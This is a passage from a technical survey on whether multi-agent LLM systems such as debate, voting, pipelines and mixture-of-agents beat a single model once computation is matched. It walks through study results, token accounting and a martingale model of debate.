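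A theorem that favours several agents shows how much the budget can matter. As Anchan and Sen explain, Tang and colleagues consider a task with *d* steps, each of which a single agent gets right with probability σ. It completes the whole task with probability σ^*d*. In the multi-agent system, *N* agents attempt every step, and an aggregator picks a correct attempt with probability *r* if there is one. The probability of success is then

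[*r*(1 − (1 − σ)^*N*)]^*d*

With σ = 0.9 and 20 steps, the single agent succeeds 12% of the time. Three agents per step succeed 98% of the time with a perfect aggregator, or 35% with one that picks correctly 95% of the time. But they make 60 attempts to the single agent's 20, not counting the aggregator's work. The result doesn't contradict the data processing inequality, because Tang and colleagues give the two systems different amounts of computation and neither consists of ideal readers.

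I(Y;H|M) also can't be measured directly on ordinary tasks, because nobody knows the probabilities an ideal reader would assign. Ao and colleagues had to use GPT-4.1 mini's probabilities as a stand-in. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) avoids this problem by using synthetic cases for which the ideal predictions can be calculated exactly. In other cases, a drop in accuracy may mean that the message lacked information or that the receiver failed to use the information it contained.

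The theorems show that, given the same evidence, ideal readers exchanging messages cannot do better than one ideal reader with the full record. Real models fall short of this limit both alone and in groups, so measuring any loss from communicating in text requires experiments that give the single model and the group the same evidence and the same computation.

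## Debate and voting among copies of one model

In a debate among copies of one model, every agent sees the whole question, so a fair comparison with a baseline requires only equal computation. The usual baseline is a vote among independent samples that uses the same amount of computation as the debate.

### How a debate runs

Yilun Du and colleagues described the standard procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several agents, often three copies of one model, first answer the question separately. Their answers can differ because the software samples tokens at random. The software then copies each agent's answer and reasoning into the other agents' prompts. Each agent reads these along with the question and its own last answer, then writes a new answer. After a fixed number of rounds, the software returns the most common answer.

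Suppose three agents solve a word problem and answer 42, 42 and 36, and only the third has noticed a discount. In the next round, the other two may recognize the discount and switch to 36, or the third may switch to 42 to match the majority. The prompt leaves the agents to decide whether to switch. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) reprints a version that instructs each agent to use the others' opinions "carefully as additional advice".

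Du and colleagues reported large gains from debate over a single answer, but their debate produced nine answers, three from each of three agents, and they compared it with a vote among only three. Huang, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), with the same prompt and GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They used all 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, where the original had used 100. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time. Debate reached 83.2% after one exchange and did not improve after a second (83.0%). Voting scored 82.5% with three answers, 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. With nine answers each, debate scored about five points lower than voting.

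### Equal budgets with newer models

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the largest comparison of debate and voting to date, covering 23 open models from eleven developers, with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. It uses small models because the best ones already answer nearly every question on the usual tests, which leaves debate little to improve. For each model, it compares a three-round debate among three copies with a vote among nine independent samples. The table gives the average accuracy over the 23 models.

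| Test | One agent | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 points on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations. It did not beat voting by more than chance would explain on any of these benchmarks or on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, and it was clearly worse than voting on CommonsenseQA.

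Debate and voting generated about the same number of tokens. When the tokens they read are also counted, debate used 3.4 times as many as voting, so matching the two on total tokens would have allowed voting about 30 samples instead of nine.

Two technical errors nearly changed these results, in opposite directions. In a debate the prompt grows with each round, and five models that reason at length filled their context windows and returned empty answers, which the scoring software marked as wrong. In the comparison that Ferreira and colleagues used to check this, debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points, but by only 0.06 after they reran the affected cases with larger windows. On GPQA Diamond, the software mistakenly limited some models to 4,096 tokens per answer instead of 40,960. Independent samples broke off mid-derivation, while debaters could pick up a conclusion from one another, so debate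 seemed to lead by 3.2 points until the researchers removed the limit. Older studies that didn't check for such errors may have reported effects of the software as effects of debate.

Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, compared a single answer, a vote among three samples, and a debate between two agents that ended with a moderator's verdict. Each method was limited to 960 generated tokens per question. They tested two 8-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and on MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several passages. Debate scored highest in one of the four combinations of model and dataset, Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, with 43.7% against 40.3% for the vote.

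The ceiling limited what each method could use, but actual use differed widely. On MuSiQue, a typical debate generated between 422 and 518 tokens, depending on the model, and a typical vote between 26 and 117, so debate's one win could be due to extra computation. Debate's worst result was on GSM8K, where Llama scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with the vote. That comparison may be unfair to debate, because each debater had only 192 tokens for its first answer and 128 for its rebuttal, which may be too few for a worked calculation regardless of what the other agent writes.

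### What reading the other answers does

These studies compare whole methods. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) isolates the effect of reading other agents' answers by keeping the number of agents and rounds fixed and varying only what the agents read. Ten copies of a model answered, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each copy read its own last answer and those of the nine others, with each peer's reasoning cut to about 140 tokens. In the condition called isolated self-correction, each copy read only its own last answer. In a third condition, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt is harmful in itself.

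On 100 hard MMLU questions from subjects such as college physics and formal logic, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% with isolated self-correction, 65.0% with unrelated reasoning and 60.7% with debate. Unrelated text lowered the score only slightly, so most of the six-point gap between self-correction and debate came from what the agents' peers had written about the question, not from the longer prompt. Debate also used 17,401 tokens per question, compared with 6,170 for self-correction.

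The name "self-correction" can be misleading because this condition also ends in a vote among ten agents. Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that a single model usually becomes less accurate when it reviews its own answer without outside help. Bertalanič and Fortuna give a margin of error of about 5 points either way, which would be right for 300 separate questions, but they ran the same 100 questions three times, so the actual margin is larger.

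Their largest test, 1,017 maths problems with unusually large numbers, showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Qwen scored 61.0% with self-correction, 63.2% with unrelated reasoning and 58.8% with debate, so extra text alone did not lower its score. For Llama 3.1 8B, debate and self-correction did not differ significantly on either test. Ministral 3 8B, from the French company Mistral, scored 48.3% on the maths problems with self-correction, 31.3% with unrelated reasoning and 20.7% with debate, so more than half of its drop under debate came from having any extra text in the prompt.

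Debate also made Qwen's agents agree more. On the MMLU questions, 90.1% of agents ended on their team's most common answer after debate, compared with 81.7% after self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever opinion is in the prompt. But high agreement doesn't prove sycophancy, since the most common answer is often correct and an agent may have good reason to adopt it.

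Qwen's agents gave up 12.9% of their correct answers and replaced 18.9% of their wrong ones with the correct answer. These changes nearly cancel out because the agents started with more correct answers than wrong ones. If 57.3% are right at the start, which was Qwen's accuracy with a single answer, about 7 in every 100 answers go from right to wrong and about 8 go from wrong to right.

### A model of debate in which nothing changes on average

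Choi and colleagues proved that the flows cancel exactly under certain assumptions. In their model, an agent holds a positive number for each possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's number divided by the sum of all its numbers, and it gives each answer with probability equal to its belief. After every round, the agent counts how many agents, including itself, gave each answer, and adds each count to its number for that answer.

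Suppose three identical agents debate a question with two possible answers. Each starts with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the correct answer is 3/5. After the first round, each agent adds the same three answers to its counts, which then sum to 8.

| Correct answers in round one | Probability | New belief in the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |
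| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |

If we weight each new belief by its probability, the average is again 60%. The general proof takes one line. Suppose an agent's numbers sum to *S* and its belief in the correct answer is *p*, so that its number for that answer is *pS*. It reads *N* answers, of which on average *pN* are correct. Its expected new belief is then

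(*pS* + *pN*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A single debate can end well or badly, but the gains and losses balance over many debates.

In the example, voting does improve accuracy. The majority of the three first answers is correct 64.8% of the time, compared with 60% for one agent. After one exchange the majority is correct 64.2% of the time, and after two exchanges 63.9%. By then the debate has produced nine answers. The majority of nine independent answers from the same agent would be correct 73.3% of the time. The exchanges don't change each agent's average accuracy, but the later answers all depend on the same three first answers, so a vote among them draws on less independent information.

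The model's most important assumption is that agents only count answers. Such an agent would give the discount argument from the word problem no more weight than the mistake it corrects. If valid reasoning persuades real agents more often than invalid reasoning does, their belief in the correct answer should rise. Choi and colleagues tested an extreme version of this by using the answer key to lock in every correct answer as soon as an agent gave it. On formal logic questions, the accuracy of a five-round debate rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. In practice there is no answer key, but the result shows how much accuracy debaters lose by abandoning correct answers.

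The theorem also requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read one another satisfy this condition. If a weak agent reads two strong ones, its expected belief rises, and theirs may fall. The example also assumed that the correct answer is the more likely one. If each agent started with a 40% belief in the correct answer, a majority of nine independent answers would be correct only 26.7% of the time, so the vote would do worse than one agent.

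Choi and colleagues had five copies of Qwen2.5-7B answer questions from seven tests. A vote on their first answers scored 76.9% on average, while a vote after two rounds of debate scored 73.8%. The gap came from a test of 100 arithmetic problems, on which the vote without debate scored 99% and the vote after debate scored 76%. On the other six tests, the averages were 73.2% without debate and 73.4% with it, which fits better with the theory that debate doesn't change accuracy. Debate did worse on arithmetic than the theory predicts, since a single agent scored 81%.

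### Errors that copies share

Neither voting nor debate can remove an error that all the copies are likely to make. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on 60% of two-option questions and a 20% chance on the rest. One sample is right 56% of the time. A vote among nine samples raises this to just under 60%, and even nine thousand samples would not raise it above 60%, because adding samples makes the wrong answer more likely to win on the questions the model usually gets wrong. Statisticians call such errors *correlated* because one sample's mistake makes the same mistake by another more likely.

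In the study by Hu and colleagues, all three of Llama's samples gave the same answer on 127 of the 300 MuSiQue questions, and that answer was correct only 52% of the time. So on about 61 questions, three independent attempts reached the same wrong answer. Debate brought no net gain on the 127 questions, since it corrected 17 wrong votes but turned 18 correct ones wrong.

Debate did better on the 74 questions where all three samples differed. The vote was right on 16% of them and debate on 35%, with debate correcting 16 wrong answers and spoiling 2 right ones. But when all three answers differ there is no majority, so a three-sample vote on these questions is no better than picking one sample. A larger vote might have gained as much as debate did.

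This suggests using debate only when samples disagree. When Hu and colleagues tried it, accuracy was higher than with the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but both gains could be due to chance. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) reports a better balance of accuracy and token use from a similar rule, which uses the probabilities a model assigns to its own tokens to decide when one agent needs help. Such rules save tokens on easy questions, but they can't detect mistakes the model is confident about.

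Developers have tried to make copies differ more. Ferreira and colleagues varied how randomly the copies sampled, which changed the accuracy of the vote by less than half a point. They also assigned personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Three nearly identical personas lowered the accuracy of debate by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA. Very different personas lowered it less, but debate was still less accurate on average than with no personas. However, when Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting, a difference of five questions out of 272. A persona changes the prompt, not the weights, so a copy told to be a doctor knows no more medicine than the others.

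These failures are weak evidence about whether text can convey a skill, because the reader already has every skill the writer has. When debate does worse than independent answers, the likely causes are shared errors and the adoption of wrong answers. The transcripts that Ferreira and colleagues examined support this view, since agents who changed their answers corrected a mistake nearly twice as often as they introduced one. The messages helped, but using the same number of tokens to draw new samples helped at least as much. Debate has succeeded more clearly when the agents hold different evidence.

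### A result in favour of exchange

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, reached a different conclusion using a different measure of efficiency. They estimated how long each method would run on a set of graphics processors, including the time for arithmetic and for loading the model's weights from memory. The processors must load the weights again for every token they generate, but only once to read a whole prompt. An agent can therefore read other agents' answers quickly even when they contain many tokens.

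Llama 3.1 70B scored 64.3% on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when it answered each question once. Voting did best with ten samples, scoring 68.7%, and debate did best with four agents, scoring 70.0%. A method called *mixture-of-agents* scored 71.4%. Several copies answer in parallel, the next layer of copies reads those answers and writes improved ones, and after several layers a final copy combines them into one answer. Each layer reads only the answers from the layer before it, so the prompts don't keep growing as they can in a debate.

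Each of these figures has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the debate's 1.3-point lead over the vote could be noise. Mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead is more convincing because similar settings also did well, including on a second test. But Wunderlich and colleagues tried 34 settings in all and compared the best one for each method. Debate and mixture-of-agents each had two parameters to vary, the number of agents and the number of rounds or layers, while the vote had only the number of samples. A method tried in more settings is more likely to get a high score by luck. The models were also of the older kind that doesn't reason at length before answering.

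If the lead is real, copies can gain from reading one another's text. An extra sample can only add one more vote for an answer, but a copy that reads five attempts can combine correct steps from different ones and reach an answer that none of them gave. Voting in this study had also stopped improving at around ten samples, so exchange may be a better use of a large budget than of a small one. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting when the budget is no more than three times what one answer requires.

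The same study also shows that messages from a weaker model can make a stronger model less accurate. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 64.3% by itself, but 52.9% when it combined proposals that were all written by copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

### Teams of different models

Models with different weights should share fewer errors than copies of one model, and so should gain more from debate. Ferreira and colleagues found some support for this. When the majority was wrong after the first round, teams of different models overturned it in 63.7% of cases, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies.

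That figure counts only cases in which the first majority was wrong, so it leaves out correct majorities that the debate reversed. A vote among more samples can also overturn a wrong majority of three. The researchers therefore compared debates by 80 teams of three different models with votes among nine samples, three from each model. The debates scored 88.4% and the votes 89.4%. The one-point gap was larger than chance would explain, and a second set of questions gave nearly the same result.

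Teams did better the stronger their members were, whether they debated or voted. Debate beat voting by 0.4 points when all three members were strong, and trailed by the most, 2.9 points, when two weak models joined one of middling strength. Debate also beat voting by 2.8 points on MMLU for teams of five agents drawn from four models, with the weakest model included twice. That was the only such win among the 20 combinations of team type and test, so it may not replicate. Most of the benefit of mixing models came from pooling their answers, which requires no conversation.

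These teams are more like a system that splits capabilities than teams of copies are, because their members know different things. But each member still attempted the whole question and could reach an answer without the others, whereas the programming model in the drug dose example depends on the message it receives.

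## Pipelines and compound systems at an equal budget

In a pipeline, a poor message can spoil the answer even if every component does its own part well. Tran and Kiela's proof favours an ideal single model. They also tested whether real pipelines perform worse than a real single model with the same budget of thinking tokens.

### Five designs against one chain of thought

Tran and Kiela took their questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue, two collections whose questions require several linked facts. For example, a question might ask for the opening date of the university that a certain film's director attended. They used only the MuSiQue questions that need four facts. The prompts contained no documents, so the models had to recall the facts. They tested two open models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

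The budget ranged from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens, not counting prompts or final answers. The single agent could spend all of it on one chain of thought. Five multi-agent designs divided it among copies of the same model:

- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, a worker carries out each step, and an aggregator returns the final answer.
- Subtask-parallel: a planner writes independent subtasks, workers solve them at the same time, and an aggregator combines the results.
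- Parallel roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic each work on the whole question.
- Debate: two components answer the question and criticise each other's answers, then a judge picks one.
- Ensemble: several workers answer independently and a judge picks one answer.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions.

| Design | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
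|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Sequential | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Subtask-parallel | 32.2% | 36.9% | 39.9% |
| Parallel roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |
| Ensemble | 28.0% | 33.3% | 42.0% |

At 1,000 tokens, the single agent led every other design by at least three points. At 10,000 tokens, parallel roles, debate and the ensemble were within a point of the single agent. The sequential and subtask-parallel designs, the only two that divide the question, stayed clearly behind. In the other three, at least two components try to answer the whole question.

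The designs that caught up with the single agent needed far more computation. The budget was only an upper limit, and the single agent usually stopped well below it. With a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens on FRAMES, Qwen's single agent used 1,307 on average, compared with 4,061 for debate and 5,571 for the ensemble. The sequential pipeline fell behind the single agent even though it used somewhat more tokens, at 1,808.

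Results varied a lot between models. On MuSiQue at 10,000 tokens, DeepSeek scored 41.7% as a single agent, 32.7% as a sequential pipeline and 36.0% in its best multi-agent design. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in a debate (45.8%) than as a single agent (42.8%), and on FRAMES its pipeline and single agent were nearly tied. With 1,175 MuSiQue questions, each score has a sampling error of nearly three points either way. That is wider than most of the intervals Tran and Kiela report, so the smaller gaps in their results may be due to chance.

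### What each worker reads

Each worker in the sequential pipeline reads the original question, the full plan, its own instruction and the outputs of earlier steps, but not the earlier workers' thinking. Because all the workers have the same weights, none of them lacks evidence or skill. A worker may still miss something useful, for example that the previous one went back and forth in its thinking between two directors with the same name before reporting one.

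The prompts also restrict each worker to its assigned step and forbid the aggregator from solving the question itself. A single agent that notices a mistake in its second step can go back and correct it, but a worker on the fourth step has instructions not to. Tran and Kiela chose this pipeline as their main comparison to isolate the effect of passing messages, but their results also reflect these restrictions.

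The published template for the debate's critic contains the opponent's answer but not the question. If the software added nothing else, a critic might see only an answer such as "1954" and have to improve on it. But debate was the most consistent of the multi-agent designs, which suggests that the critics did see the question.

### How many errors came from lost information

Tran and Kiela compared the single agent and the pipeline question by question on MuSiQue, with a budget of 1,000 tokens. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, only the single agent was right on 124 questions and only the pipeline on 72, a difference of 52 questions, or about 4.4 percentage points of accuracy. With Qwen, the counts were 96 and 60. Differences this large would rarely occur by chance.

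They then searched the systems' reasoning for the correct answer. In 23 of the 124 cases that Gemini's pipeline got wrong, the right answer appeared in its workers' reasoning but not in the final answer. These are the clearest candidates for information lost between components. But the single agent, which passes no messages, also dropped the right answer in 9 of the 72 cases it got wrong. The pipeline's 14 extra cases would explain about a quarter of its deficit. For Qwen, the percentages imply 27 such cases for the pipeline and 11 for the single agent, a difference of 16 out of a deficit of 36.

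These shares are rough. The count may be too high, because a model may mention the right name while favouring another. It may also be too low, because Gemini's reasoning is only partly visible. Even when both systems answered correctly, each one's visible reasoning contained the answer less than two thirds of the time.

In the remaining cases, the right answer never appeared in the pipeline's visible reasoning. On the questions that only the single agent got right, Gemini's pipeline considered an average of about 10 people, places or other entities, compared with about 6 for the single agent. Tran and Kiela conclude that the pipeline explored too widely and drifted from the question. Exploring widely helped on the 72 questions that only the pipeline got right. Messages that left out a constraint may have caused some of the drift, but the analysis doesn't trace individual errors to messages.

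Lost information is also only one of many ways these systems fail. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) classifies errors with a taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues that groups 14 failure modes into poor specifications, misalignment between agents and failures of verification. A worker with a badly written instruction, or a system that stops without checking its answer, can fail even if every message is complete. Misalignment is the group most closely related to lost information, but two agents can work against each other even when each knows what the other knows.

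### Thinking tokens that are hard to count

In the table, the sequential pipeline is well ahead at 100 tokens, but most of that lead comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 65.4% on FRAMES as a pipeline and 36.8% as a single agent. Google's software treats the requested budget as a guide, not a strict limit, and by its count the pipeline used an average of 281 thinking tokens and the single agent used 84. Google also sets a minimum budget for some models, which may explain why several small calls together exceeded the request.

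A different problem at high budgets is that a pipeline may appear better partly because it gets the model to reason more. When Tran and Kiela allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, the reported count for the single agent was 1,687 thinking tokens, but its visible reasoning was only about 359 tokens long, the same as with a budget of 1,000. The pipeline's visible reasoning grew to 977 tokens because each call produced its own.

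To test this, Tran and Kiela asked the single agent to identify ambiguities in the question and compare at least two interpretations before answering. At 10,000 tokens, this raised Flash's accuracy on MuSiQue from 33.8% to 36.9% but lowered Qwen's from 27.1% to 24.8%, so longer reasoning doesn't help every model.

The pipeline's deficit may also depend on the model's generation. Without a limit on thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.9% on MuSiQue as a single agent and 39.6% as a pipeline, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% and 48.9%. But Flash's single agent scored 29.6% in this test, four points less than with a limit of 10,000 tokens, so scores vary between runs by about as much as the deficit itself. The best evidence of a deficit therefore comes from the two open models, whose tokens the researchers could count directly.

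To check whether memorised questions explained the deficit, a model was given another prompt to reword the MuSiQue questions thoroughly. The pipeline still trailed by four to five points with both Flash and Qwen at 1,000 tokens.

### Reasoning with most of its words replaced

Tran and Kiela imitated a context that a single model can't use well. They let Qwen reason for up to 1,000 tokens, corrupted that reasoning but not the question, and had the model answer from both.

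With clean reasoning, the single agent scored 26.0% and the sequential pipeline 22.9%. When random tokens replaced 70% of the reasoning, the single agent fell to 20.0% and the pipeline to 22.5%. When 70% was masked instead, the pipeline led by 23.1% to 22.0%, a difference well within the margin of error. Deleting words or adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences never put the pipeline clearly ahead.

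Tran and Kiela suggest that a structured pipeline can filter misleading text, but a simpler explanation is that the software corrupted only the thinking. Each worker could still pass a clean output to the next, while the single agent had no intermediate outputs. The pipeline lost less than half a point when most of its reasoning turned to noise, so it may not have relied much on that reasoning. Documents with missing or garbled passages would better test how each system copes with a bad context.

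### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Several agents can do little in parallel when the task is to recall a chain of facts. Kim and colleagues instead tested longer tasks, in which an agent acts, sees the result and decides what to do next. They ran 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark, using up to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Besides the single agent, there were four designs. In the independent design, agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them. In the centralized design, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. In the decentralized design, agents exchange messages as equals. The hybrid design has both an orchestrator and messages between agents. The table gives the average score on each benchmark across the models.

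| Benchmark | Single agent | Best multi-agent design | Relative change across designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (searching for information) | 31.8% | 34.7% | −35% to +9% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0% | −19% to +2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% | −15% to −2% |
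| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | −70% to −39% |

The changes in the last column are relative to the single agent's score, so the 81% gain on Finance-Agent is 28 points. In that benchmark, one agent can study a company's regulatory filings while another reads the news and a third assesses the company's operations, and they only need to exchange findings.

In PlanCraft, by contrast, a single agent makes a wall from a stone called diorite in three turns. It looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft. The first two agents were unnecessary because the recipe takes one lookup and every agent can see the inventory.

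The 70% loss on PlanCraft comes from the independent design, in which agents don't communicate, so it doesn't measure the effect of messages between agents. The designs with communication lost between 39% and 50%, but messages may not be the main cause of those losses. Kim and colleagues matched the total number of turns, so each agent in a team had fewer turns than the single agent. If every action depends on the one before, splitting the turns may leave no agent with enough turns to finish.

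Even with equal turns, independent teams used on average 1.6 times as many tokens as the single agent, centralized teams 3.9 times as many and hybrid teams 6.2 times as many. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proposes a useful rule for such cases in *PACE*. A multi-agent system has shown a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as much of the resource being compared. A gain is ruled out if a baseline did at least as well without using more of that resource. If these averages hold for each benchmark, the PlanCraft losses are valid evidence against the teams by this rule, but the Finance-Agent gains are not yet evidence that dividing the work is better than giving one agent more tokens.

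Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict a system's score from the model's general ability, the number of tools and agents, and measures of coordination such as message density. On held-out configurations, it explained 37% of the variation in scores. A simpler formula with only ability, tools and number of agents explained 36%, so the coordination measures added almost nothing. The full formula picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a formula based on ability alone.

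This analysis produced a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of tasks, but the benchmarks follow it only loosely. Decentralized agents gained a little on Workbench, where the single agent already scored 62.9%, while centralized agents lost 19% on Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored 34.4%. Whether the parts of a task can be done separately seems to matter more than how hard the task is.

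### Automatic designs and an expert's design

A team of models may fail because its work is poorly divided, and several research groups have written software that searches for a good division automatically. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six such frameworks with a vote among five samples. The comparison used GPT-4o, GPT-5, the open model GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro on science questions, advanced mathematics, software repair and document search.

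The vote usually did better, often at less than a tenth of the cost. With GPT-5 on the science questions, for example, it scored 87.4% for $46, while a framework called ADAS scored 85.2% for $832, including the cost of searching for a design. On document search, the vote beat all six frameworks with GPT-4o and GPT-5.

The main exception was advanced mathematics. A framework called MAS-Zero raised GPT-5's score from 33.9% to 38.2%, but it cost $1,288, compared with $116 for the vote. The same money would have paid for a vote among about 55 samples. Another framework, MAS-Orchestra, scored 37.6% for $147, a gain that is harder to attribute to extra spending. All of these comparisons slightly favour the vote, because Jwalapuram and colleagues report its best score across several sets of runs.

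Many of the generated designs were effectively votes. In a framework called DyLAN, the agents agreed immediately in about 70% of cases with GPT-4o and over 90% with GPT-5. Half of the 14 final designs from another framework, AFlow, ran one prompt three times and combined the answers. Replacing DyLAN's specialist roles with generic assistants didn't hurt accuracy (54.4% against 53.4%). Such systems rely little on messages, so their failures are better evidence about automatic design than about what gets lost in text.

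If every component is the same model, one agent can also play all the roles in turn within a single conversation, where it has the full record of earlier steps instead of summaries. According to Anchan and Sen, a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues (not the group that defined usable information) found that a single agent working over several turns matches workflows built from one model. The boundaries between agents in those workflows therefore brought no gain in accuracy, but also no measurable loss. The result doesn't extend to workflows that combine models with different skills, because one agent can't play a role that requires knowledge it lacks.

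Jwalapuram and colleagues then built a task that should suit a division of labour. Each of its 588 test problems contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors. The system must find the dates on which each investor could have reached a certain profit, then name the investor who could have done so first or last.

In the hand-designed pipeline, one component extracts the investors' names and targets. For each investor, a second component finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third does the calculations from those extracts without seeing the full tables. Ordinary Python code runs the per-investor steps in parallel and makes the final comparison.

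| Model | Vote among five: accuracy | Vote: cost | Expert pipeline: accuracy | Pipeline: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | $478 | 96.5% | $555 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | $15 | 36.1% | $5 |
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | $170 | 22.6% | $245 |

GPT-5's pipeline passed several written messages per investor and still solved 96.5% of the problems. Any loss of information, together with all other errors, therefore lowered its score by at most 3.5 points. The messages consisted of names, dates, prices and targets, which text can state exactly, and the designers knew in advance which of these the next component would need.

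This is strong evidence that a divided system can work, but weaker evidence that dividing the work produced the gain. The experts supplied a method for solving the problem, and code did the final comparison. A single GPT-5 with the same written method and a Python tool might also have scored well, but the vote had neither. It is also unclear how much the pipeline gained by keeping each prompt short. Jwalapuram and colleagues estimate in one place that the average problem has about 4,300 tokens, but say in another that it has over 50,000. If the lower figure is right, length alone is unlikely to explain why GPT-5 failed on 43% of the problems.

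GPT-4o gained almost nothing because, whatever the design, it made mistakes in finding the data and in calculating. A pipeline can't make up for a component that often fails at its own step.

### How often gains survive a fairer baseline

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined the results of nine studies, including those by Tran and Kiela, Jwalapuram and colleagues, Choi and colleagues, and Wunderlich and colleagues, along with part of Kim and colleagues' data. Multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than a vote or a baseline matched on some resource, and they were not ahead in 74% of comparisons. In 123 cases, a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model, but in 53 of these it did not beat a vote.

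In the data from Choi and colleagues, for example, debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer but 3.1 points lower than a vote among five answers, averaged over 14 combinations of model and test.

The overall average is less informative than these individual comparisons. Six of the nine studies aimed to audit claims about multi-agent systems, so they are not a random sample of the field. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted only comparisons with a matched resource, the average deficit shrank to 1.2 points. He also classifies Tran and Kiela's sequential pipeline as one agent refining its own work, since each step reads only the question and earlier outputs. Without that pipeline, Tran and Kiela's average changes from a deficit of 0.7 points to a lead of 0.2. The pipeline is still relevant to what is lost when models communicate through text, because each worker starts without its predecessor's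 thinking.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran his own test, using Llama 3.1 8B on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro and counting both input and output tokens. A three-round debate among five copies scored 56.7%, compared with an estimated 58.1% for voting using the same number of tokens, a difference too small to show which is better. Mixture-of-agents trailed voting by 7.2 points, give or take about 4.5. Wunderlich and colleagues found this method ahead, but they measured processing time instead of tokens and used a much larger Llama model, which may be better at combining proposals.

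### Retrieval, tools and checkers

The parts of a compound AI system that aren't language models can make it better than any model working alone. Search tools and databases do this by adding evidence, as the lookup tool did in Ao and colleagues' experiment.

A checker, such as a test suite that shows whether a program crashes, can also make revision more reliable. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model of revision, *p* is the share of answers that are correct, *a* is the probability that a round corrects a wrong answer, and *b* is the probability that it spoils a correct one. Each round then changes the share of correct answers by

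(1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*

This is positive when *p* is below *a*/(*a* + *b*). If we treat each of Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates with Qwen as one round, *a* is 18.9% and *b* is 12.9%, so accuracy can rise from the agents' initial 57% to at most about 59%.

Now suppose a checker accepts 95% of the changes that correct an answer and 10% of those that make a correct answer wrong. Then *a* is about 18.0% and *b* about 1.3%, which raises the limit to 93%. Real systems would probably improve less, because this limit is calculated with a constant *a*, and the errors that survive several rounds are usually the hardest to correct. A single agent can use the same checker on its own drafts, so a fair comparison has to include the checker in both systems.

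Systems that use more computation often see more evidence too. Anthropic's multi-agent research system, which the company described in June 2025, is an example. Kim and colleagues cite that description for the figure that agents consume 15 times more tokens, though they don't give the baseline. Tran and Kiela cite it for the view that much of the apparent advantage of multi-agent systems comes from more computation. In research, some of that computation goes into reading documents that a smaller system would not have reached. To test whether several agents are better than one, an experiment would have to give a single agent the same search tools and total number of tokens, even if it needed several context windows in succession.

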